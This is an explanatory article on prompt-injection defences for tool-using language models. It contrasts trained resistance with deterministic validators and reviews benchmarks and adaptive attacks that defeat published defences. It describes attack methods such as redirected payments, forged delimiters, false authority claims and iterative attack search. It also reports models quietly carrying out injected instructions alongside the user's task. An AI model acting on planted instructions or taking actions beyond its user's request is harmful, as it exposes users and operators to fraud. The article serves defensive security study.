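# Learned resistance and deterministic checks as defences against prompt injection in tool-using language models

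## What is prompt injection, and what are the two kinds of defence?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker plants text in something the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a database record, and the text makes the model act against the intent of its user or operator. If the model can only answer questions, the result is a bad answer. But companies now connect models to tools that send messages, change records and pay bills. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, warned that an injection can now set off a chain of real actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026).

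Developers defend against prompt injection in two ways. They can train the model to ignore text planted by an attacker, which makes an attack less likely to work. Or they can put program code between the model and its tools that lets only permitted actions through. Only the code can guarantee that other actions are blocked, though it is easy to assume that training gives the same protection.

Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name that September. At the time, people pictured attackers typing instructions straight into a chatbot. Researchers began publishing work on attacks through documents and web pages in 2023.

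### How a tool-using model works

By itself, a language model can only turn text into more text, so it cannot pay an invoice. To let it take such actions, a developer writes functions, called tools, and describes each one in the context, which is the text the model works from. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. When a tool would help, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the name of a function and typed arguments. A separate program detects the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it answers the user.

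*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a language model's input as one large document that keeps growing. Each message in a conversation adds text to that document, as does each tool result.

The model only proposes function calls, however. A program always sits between the proposal and the function, and a developer can put a check there. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran this loop with two small open-weights models for up to six turns per task, and passed every proposed call through whichever defence they were testing.

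Suppose a small manufacturer uses a language model as an accounts assistant. The model reads emails from suppliers, can call `pay_invoice(supplier_id, amount)`, and writes a weekly report to a manager. When a supplier emails an invoice for £4,200, the program adds the email to the context, and the model outputs a call to `pay_invoice` with the supplier's identifier and the amount. The program then makes the payment and adds a confirmation to the context after the email. On Friday the model writes its report from the context, which by then contains the operator's instructions, the manager's request, and the text of every email sent to the accounts address that week, whoever sent it.

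### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values to the database engine separately so that the engine never executes a value. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect the same fix for language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (short chunks of text) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

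Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data by wrapping an email in tags or adding a note that what follows is for information only. These markers are text in the same stream as the email. They change how likely the model is to follow an instruction inside the email, sometimes by a lot, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore one. Aljumaily and colleagues also cite Zverev and others, who devised a formal measure of how well models separate instructions from data and found that the models they evaluated did it poorly.

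In direct injection the attacker types to the model, while in indirect injection the attacker's text arrives through a document, a page or a tool result, and the user is usually the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's chat feature. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to violate its safety policies, though one attack can do both. An injection that makes the accounts assistant send a fraudulent payment need not violate any safety policy, because the assistant is meant to pay suppliers.

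Indirect injection is the danger for this assistant, because the attacker needs only an email address to write to. Attacks A and B both arrive by email. In attack A, the attacker tries to redirect a payment by getting the model to call `pay_invoice` with the identifier of a supplier account that the attacker controls. In attack B, the attacker wants the model to add a sentence to the weekly report telling the manager that a supplier passed an audit, although no audit took place.

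The second kind of attack falls under what Greshake and colleagues called manipulated content, which covers wrong summaries of documents and emails. They expected people to believe the results because language models sound authoritative. Attack B moves no money until the manager acts on the report, so until then there is no payment for a check to examine.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name for what happens in attack A, the "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't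 have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the company's billing records with debugging output.

The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to keep the two separate. His solution was the capability, a permission that both identifies a particular thing and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply permission for the output file along with its identity, and he had no permission for the billing file.

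The accounts assistant has the company's authority to pay, but text in a stranger's email can steer it. Aljumaily and colleagues describe an injected agent as a confused deputy in this sense. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy, but can only make a model's confusion rarer and less damaging. To estimate the risk, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools and considering the worst case. For an accounts assistant with no check behind it, that is a payment of any amount to any supplier identifier that `pay_invoice` will accept.

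### Resistance and validators

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, sort the defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. They count training the model, defensive instructions in its prompt, and classifiers that look for attacks as probabilistic.

Model-level resistance is a defence of this kind. It is a model's learned tendency to ignore injected instructions, and developers produce it mainly by further training on examples of planted text. This tendency is a soft prior, meaning that it makes an outcome unlikely but suitable input can outweigh it. Everything in the context affects the model's next token. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions that arrive in an email, but the email's text also influences the model, and its author can keep rewriting it. Nobody can tell from inspecting the model how strong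 that influence must be to overcome the training.

A validator is code outside the model that accepts or rejects an output or a tool call by fixed rules. For `pay_invoice`, it might check whether the supplier is on an approved list and whether the amount matches an open invoice. It does not need to read the email. If the model proposes a payment to an identifier that is not on the list, the validator rejects the call, whatever led the model to propose it.

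A deterministic check can form a trust boundary, which is a point in a system that nothing passes without a check that does not depend on the good behaviour of the party being checked. The model's own resistance cannot form a trust boundary, because it is the behaviour that the check must not depend on. A deterministic backstop is a validator that a developer puts behind the model to limit the damage when resistance fails.

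A check outside the model can still enforce the wrong rules. Kolluri and colleagues claim provable protection only where developers have labelled the data and specified the policies correctly. A validator that checks identifiers but not amounts, for example, will always let through an inflated payment to an approved supplier. As Aljumaily and colleagues frame it, the argument for learned resistance is that the model is unlikely to obey injected instructions. The argument for an outside check is that it allows only a bounded set of actions, which leaves the defender to ask whether the policy and the code are right. Those are ordinary engineering questions, though not necessarily easy ones.

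A second language model used as a detector is a learned defence, though it is easy to mistake for a deterministic check. It reads incoming emails, or the calls that the first model proposes, and flags whatever looks like an attack. It is separate from the first model, and ordinary code may enforce its verdict, but the verdict still comes from learned tendencies. A detector that screens emails also has to read the attacker's text, so the text can influence the detector too.

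Aljumaily and colleagues list their detector as not deterministic. *ReasAlign* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, classifies separate detector models as model-level defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also classifies detectors that examine a model's internal states as model-level defences, and contrasts them with what it calls execution-level defences.

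A detector is "probabilistic" here in the sense that no one can say beforehand which emails it will miss, even if an engineer runs it so that the same email always gets the same verdict. With a check against the list of approved suppliers, anyone who has the list can say which identifiers will pass.

Detectors can still block many attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two models. With no defence, the smaller model proposed the attacker's tool call in 67% of attack episodes, and the larger in 86%. When the researchers marked the untrusted text and added a detector (the same model, prompted to act as a classifier), those shares fell to 12% and 0%. All the attacks were static, so the 0% is limited evidence of how well the defence would work against attacks that adapt to it.

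### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Some researchers instead count successful campaigns, where one attacker may try many times and needs to succeed only once. A campaign in one simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues can include up to 25 attempts, so the campaign success rate is not comparable with a rate per attempt.

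A static attack uses text fixed in advance, often written for an older model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the text with knowledge of the defence. Static tests mislead because a developer can easily build a defence that stops a known list of attacks and little else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

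Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same setting. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. One of those goals, which closely resembles attack A, is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

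After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to decide whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. The benchmark has since grown, so percentages from different years may not cover the same cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of task and goal.

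## How is a model trained to resist injected instructions, and how often does it still fail?

Developers train a model to resist injected instructions by giving it examples of inputs that contain them, paired with correct answers that do only the user's task. The methods differ mainly in where the attacks come from. Researchers at first built them from templates, and some large developers now train a second model to generate them.

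### The instruction hierarchy

In April 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the parts of the context by authority. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's messages, then whatever the tools return. For the accounts assistant, an operator's rule about new suppliers outranks a request from the manager, and both outrank a supplier's email.

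To teach the ranking, Wallace and colleagues generated examples in which lower-ranked instructions either fitted the higher-ranked ones or conflicted with them. The training answer followed the lower-ranked instructions if they fitted, but if they conflicted, it was the answer the model would have given without seeing them. Any instruction inside a tool result counted as a conflict, so if a user wanted a summary of an email that also contained an instruction to pay someone, the correct answer was the summary alone.

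That work is old, but the ranking is still in use. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) reports that major providers such as OpenAI publish specifications that rank system messages highest and tool results lowest.

The ranking doesn't settle every case. If the manager asks the assistant to deal with whatever the week's supplier emails request, the instructions in those emails are part of the job, and the model has to judge which of them the manager would want it to follow.

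### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues released in 2024, splits the work between a program and the model. The program puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separate slots, each marked with reserved tokens. It also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so that an attacker cannot forge the start of a new instruction. The slots would achieve little without fine-tuning, so the researchers took ordinary pairs of instruction and data, planted a second instruction in some of the data, and trained the model to answer only the original one.

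StruQ's training only makes the correct answer more likely. SecAlign, which Chen and another group of colleagues released later in 2024, also makes the wrong answer less likely. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers already used to teach models which of two answers people prefer. For each training example, the researchers minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

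- $x$ is the whole input, which consists of the trusted instruction and data with an injected instruction inside it.
- $y_w$ is the wanted answer, which responds to the trusted instruction.
- $y_l$ is the unwanted answer, which responds to the injected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy that the researchers made before this training. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become.
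- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant. The smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the frozen copy to bring the loss down.

At the start both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is 0, $\sigma$ gives one half and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the wanted answer ten times more likely and the unwanted answer 100,000 times less likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the bracket rises to 1.38 and the loss falls to 0.22. Factors of that size are not unusual, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

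The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, and a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Training can therefore make the unwanted answer extremely unlikely, but not impossible, on inputs like those in the training set. The formula gives no guarantee for inputs unlike those.

In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared StruQ and SecAlign with their own method on four open-weights models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded 55% to 94% of the time against the undefended models and at most 1.9% of the time against those trained with StruQ or SecAlign. On a second benchmark, where each example had its own injected instruction, SecAlign's protection varied with the base model. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on two of the models but 35% of the time on Falcon3-7B. Training also made the answers worse. A judge model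 preferred them to a reference model's answers less often, by 3 to 11 percentage points on the first benchmark and 6 to 24 points on the second.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues followed with Meta SecAlign, a family of open-weights models that come with this kind of training.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on template attacks learns to resist those templates and similar texts. Developers get more variety by having another model write the attacks. A program places each attack in a tool result, and the model in training works on the user's task with that result in its context. A grader checks whether the model took the action the attacker wanted and whether it finished the task. In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the developer rewards the model for finishing the task without taking that action. The developer can also reward the attacking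 model when its attacks succeed, so that the attacks improve along with the defence.

Training has to reward the model for finishing the task as well as for resisting injections. Otherwise, the model could resist every injection by ignoring all tool results, which would leave it unable to do tasks such as reading an invoice.

Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios in which an automated system had planted injections aimed at sensitive information. It reported a lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. One adaptive attack tries candidate texts on the target model and keeps refining the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The two models differ in more than this training, so the training may not account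 for the whole drop.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most robust model yet against prompt injection, and says that OpenAI scaled up this approach to train Astra.

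### Aids that leave the weights alone

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change what goes into the context. Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from trusted text. A program can put delimiters around an email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole email in a form that a capable model can still read. In its instructions to the model, the company explains the marking and says not to obey anything in the marked text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft still uses spotlighting, along with hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields.

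Some of these simple aids help a good deal against fixed attacks. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several on five models, using a benchmark of agents that work through a computer's command line. It selected 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Telling the model to disregard injections cut this rate to 14.3%, and putting labelled delimiters around everything the agent read cut it to about 26%. Paraphrasing the text before the model saw it cut the average only to about 42%, and made attacks more successful against two of the five models.

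The explicit instruction's effect on usefulness varied widely between models. Under attack, it raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42 percentage points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 17 points.

#### Learned delimiters

The effect of a delimiter made of ordinary characters depends on the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues instead trained the delimiters. They added four tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. The program wraps every input in these tokens. During training, the researchers froze the model and adjusted only the four tokens' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

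Their training objective has two parts. The first raises the probability of the answer the undefended model gives when there is no attack. The second, which has a smaller weight, favours that answer over the one the undefended model gives under attack. It resembles SecAlign's objective but has no frozen reference model.

When the researchers put all four tokens at the front of the input and trained them on the first part alone, attacks on Llama3.1-8B succeeded 23% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 0.5% when the tokens were at the boundaries. The full method matched or beat StruQ and SecAlign on several benchmarks, and three of the four models gave slightly better answers with it than with no defence.

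Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks that forge the delimiters, and these succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. But the training data included the same five forms of forgery, so the result is weak evidence that the model would resist other attacks. The tokens are also not a trust boundary in the security sense, despite being called "trust-boundary delimiters", because they protect nothing unless the model acts on them.

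#### Mock tool calls

If models trust tool results least, a developer might try to reduce the risk of injection by presenting untrusted text as the result of a tool call that never happened. Gros and Gleave expected this to help, and tested it in three tasks on seven models that judged other models' answers. They used an automated search to find text that would win a favourable verdict. The attacks were static, meaning that a single text had to work on every question.

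Wrapping the text did not broadly help. It usually raised the attack success rate when the judge had to mark maths answers right or wrong. It had a smaller effect on the other two tasks, where no model reliably benefited.

Gros and Gleave suggest that training may be the cause, because the tool results a model sees there, such as search hits and program output, are usually correct. A model could learn to treat what a tool returns as true even while it learns not to follow instructions in it. They ran the models at default settings, but when they replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning, the attacks succeeded less often and wrapping was no longer a disadvantage. The finding may not hold for models that reason at length, but a developer shouldn't assume that the wrapper is safe.

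#### Detector models

Developers make a detector by fine-tuning a model on texts labelled "attack" or "harmless", or by prompting a general model. The detector gives each text a score, and a program blocks or flags any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless texts. If the accounts assistant receives 1,000 harmless emails a week and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review those ten emails or the suppliers who sent them get no reply.

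Google runs detectors of this kind on top of the training it gives Gemini. How well a detector works depends heavily on what it has learned to look for. Nguyen and colleagues tried Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two classifiers for unsafe chat, and attacks on the study's vulnerable subset still succeeded about 44% of the time. An instruction to upload a file or change a setting doesn't look much like an unsafe conversation. This result doesn't measure how well detectors built specifically for injections work.

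### How often current models fail

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several laboratories. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The competition had 41 scenarios, and the published rates cover 37 of them. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and showed no sign of the attack in its final answer.

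These adaptive attackers saw the conversation in advance, knew which tool call to aim for, and could revise a text after seeing how the model responded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nguyen and colleagues say the models tested included frontier systems with deployed defences. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

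Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers seldom know so much about their target. But the rates are lower than they would otherwise be because an attack counts only if it also stays hidden. When only the harmful action was checked, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 16% of the time, and more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 failed 1% to 3% of the time. These figures are more relevant to the accounts assistant, because a fraudulent payment leaves the account whether or not the model mentions it.

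The competition also gives some evidence that training matters more than general ability. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance, and not to a statistically significant degree. The differences between model families were larger. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. The competition also included Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which the researchers group with the open-weights models. These were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

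Nguyen and colleagues found higher rates with a different design. They tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 kinds of attack, running each model once on every compatible pair of task and attack. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the main runs had no added safeguards. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a judge model, and 15.4% according to program checks on what had changed in the system. The judge model's rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview, but a spending cap had cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its low rate is not evidence of resistance.

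The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated an injected instruction as a required step of the task and carried it out along with the real work. A user who checked only whether the work was done would usually have found nothing wrong.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded before and replayed them inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22.4% succeeded again.

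#### The developers' own figures

Developers report results for newer models in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds a result for web browsing, and VentureBeat reports on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, "not given" means the setting was not published with the figure.

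| Model and test | Attempts | Adaptive attack? | Extra safeguards | Attacker succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 1 (average per query) | Automated attacker; adaptation not given | Not given | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, 1,810 saved attacks | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not given | Not given | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
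| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not given | Not given | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Not given | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Not given | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Not given | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
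| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Not given | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

The results for Astra and Opus 5 at 15 attempts cannot be ranked, although Opus 5's is better, because the two companies' tests do not appear to be equivalent. Both companies also published a figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Gray Swan's benchmark at 15 attempts. Anthropic's figure was 20.0% and OpenAI's was 27.0%, so the attacks or the set-up must have differed.

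Opus 4.5's failure rate also varies widely between tests, which is another reason not to compare results across them. Attackers in a competition succeeded on 0.5% of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in a different Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. On GPT-Red's indirect attacks, OpenAI's failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, although Astra was trained using attacks generated with the same approach. On Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The zero failure rate across 129 browsing scenarios is also encouraging, but it would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% even if those scenarios were a random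 sample of real attacks.

### The case for learned resistance

A validator needs a policy that someone has written before the attack. Writing one is fairly easy for `pay_invoice` but much harder for an assistant that takes open-ended requests, because an action that is wrong today may be what the manager asks for tomorrow. A trained model doesn't need a list of permitted actions. It can assess an instruction in an email against what the user asked for, even in situations no engineer foresaw, and every company that uses the model benefits without extra work.

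This training also seems to make a model only slightly less useful, at least when the developer rewards it for finishing the task. Google DeepMind found no significant loss. Zhao and colleagues measured larger drops for StruQ and SecAlign, but those were small models trained in a comparatively simple way.

A model can act on the meaning of free prose, which fixed rules mostly can't. The false audit sentence in attack B is ordinary English in a field that accepts it. A resistant model may recognise that the email, not the manager, is telling it to write the sentence, and leave it out.

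There is less evidence for this last advantage than for resistance to harmful actions, because only 2 of the 41 competition scenarios judged success purely on the model's written response. An attacker also may not need to give an instruction. In the maths-marking task that Gros and Gleave used, successful attacks often claimed that someone had already verified the answer. A supplier's email could similarly state that the audit took place, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions from strangers might still believe it.

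## Why is a low failure rate not a trust boundary?

A failure rate measures how often the attacks in a particular test succeeded, but a trust boundary has to hold against anything an attacker might send, including untested text. A model that fails 0.1% of the time is much safer than one that fails 10% of the time, but neither figure limits how often the model will fail once an attacker searches for text that works.

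### A starting value plus what the context adds

Let $p$ be the probability that the accounts assistant obeys an instruction planted in an email. The log-odds of obeying are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and negative when $p$ is lower. A simple picture of learned resistance is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c(x)$$

- $b$ is a starting value that comes from training.
- $x$ is the text in the context, and $c(x)$ is the amount that this text adds to the starting value or takes away from it.

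If $b$ is −7 and the email adds nothing, the model obeys about 0.09% of the time. An email that adds 2 raises this to 0.7%, and one that adds 7 raises it to 50%. If the developer then lowers $b$ to −9 with further training, the email that adds 7 works only 12% of the time, and the attacker needs one that adds 9 to get back to 50%.

Training changes the first term, but the attacker chooses much of the context that determines the second, $c(x)$. The company's own instructions and markings are also part of that context and can lower $c(x)$, but an attacker who knows or guesses them can tailor the email to them.

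This is an illustration, not a measured law. Training probably also changes how much each text adds, so a real model may have no single starting value. Aljumaily and colleagues use a similar starting value in their simulations, but these cannot confirm such a rule because they assume it.

There is a limit in principle to how much an email of a given length can influence the model, but a developer can't find it by trying every possible text, because there are about $10^{500}$ ways to write 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000. David C gives a similar reason for distrusting filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another way to say the same thing. The check against the list of approved suppliers doesn't have this problem, because rewriting the email can't add an identifier to the list.

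### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the failure rate $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Cutting a low failure rate by a factor of ten therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

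Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times and the model nearly always responds the same way, the later copies add almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success. Failures may also cluster at a few companies. Suppose 1% of companies have set up their assistants so badly that every injection works, and the other 99% are immune. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, and an attacker who tries 100 times against one randomly chosen company still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

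For this reason, published figures are lower than the formula predicts from the success rate for a single attempt. The table compares the published and predicted figures.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
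| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

Persistence still helped the attacker a great deal in these tests.

### Attackers who learn from each failure

The formula can also understate the risk because it doesn't account for an attacker learning from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much this learning helps. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. Every attacker faced every defender five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker saw its earlier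 attempts, the defender's responses and the scores, while the defender started afresh in every round.

When the researchers counted only the first round, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. By round 15 the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. (The abstract on the conference's website gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, which differs from the revised paper.)

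Across all three defenders, attackers won 3 contests in the first round and another 32 in the next two. By round 15 they had won 11.4% of contests, compared with the 4.7% that the formula predicts from the first-round rate. Three wins are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely, but the researchers also tested the effect of learning directly. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones won none of 36.

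The models in these contests had no tools. An attack succeeded if the defender's output contained a forbidden decision or piece of text, so the rates don't show how often a harmful action would have been carried out.

#### Averages hide weak spots

The defenders' weaknesses were also very uneven, so an attacker who knows where a model is weak can succeed more often than its average failure rate suggests. In one scenario, the defender had to avoid revealing a secret from an earlier user's session. When Jain and colleagues repeated this scenario with more contests, Opus gave the secret away in 30 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, the attacker falsely claimed the authority to change a paper's review scores. Gemini accepted the claim in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none.

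In one scenario, which resembles attack B, a model assesses a vendor's security, and the attacker controls one answer in the vendor's questionnaire. Gemini gave the vendor an undeserved passing score in 7 of 15 contests, while Opus and GPT-5.4 never did.

Defensive instructions also helped unevenly. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, this cut the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. The added paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false authority, but the secret leaked as often as before.

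An attacker who has found an input that works can use it again. Researchers replayed the inputs from 62 contests in which the attack succeeded. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against a different model. After a first success, the average success rate across all attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often that attacker will succeed.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

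Nasr and colleagues tested whether each of 12 defences could survive an attacker who knew how it worked and had plenty of computing power. For each defence, they chose the attack method that seemed most likely to succeed. One automated method trained a model to write attacks, and another repeatedly altered promising texts and kept the best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

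AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. StruQ failed in every case, although the attacker's goal there was only to make the model output a fixed phrase.

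Detectors did little better. The automated search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a detector could not have caught them without also flagging many more ordinary messages. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively beat all of them.

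These results show that the defences can fail, but not how likely they are to fail against a fraudster with an email account. Nasr and colleagues chose not to tightly limit the attacker's effort, and two of the 12 defences were designed against jailbreaks. The trained defences had also learned from attacks their developers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition research, the training that produced real robustness generated new attacks as it went along, and it made models robust only to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker, so the 96% for Meta SecAlign is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

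An earlier study supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases and got past each one more than half the time. One defence, a fine-tuned detector, flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks. After the researchers adapted the attacks, it flagged 1 of those aimed at one agent and 10 of those aimed at the other. But the two agents used small, old models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the researchers had full access to the weights, which attackers of commercial models usually lack.

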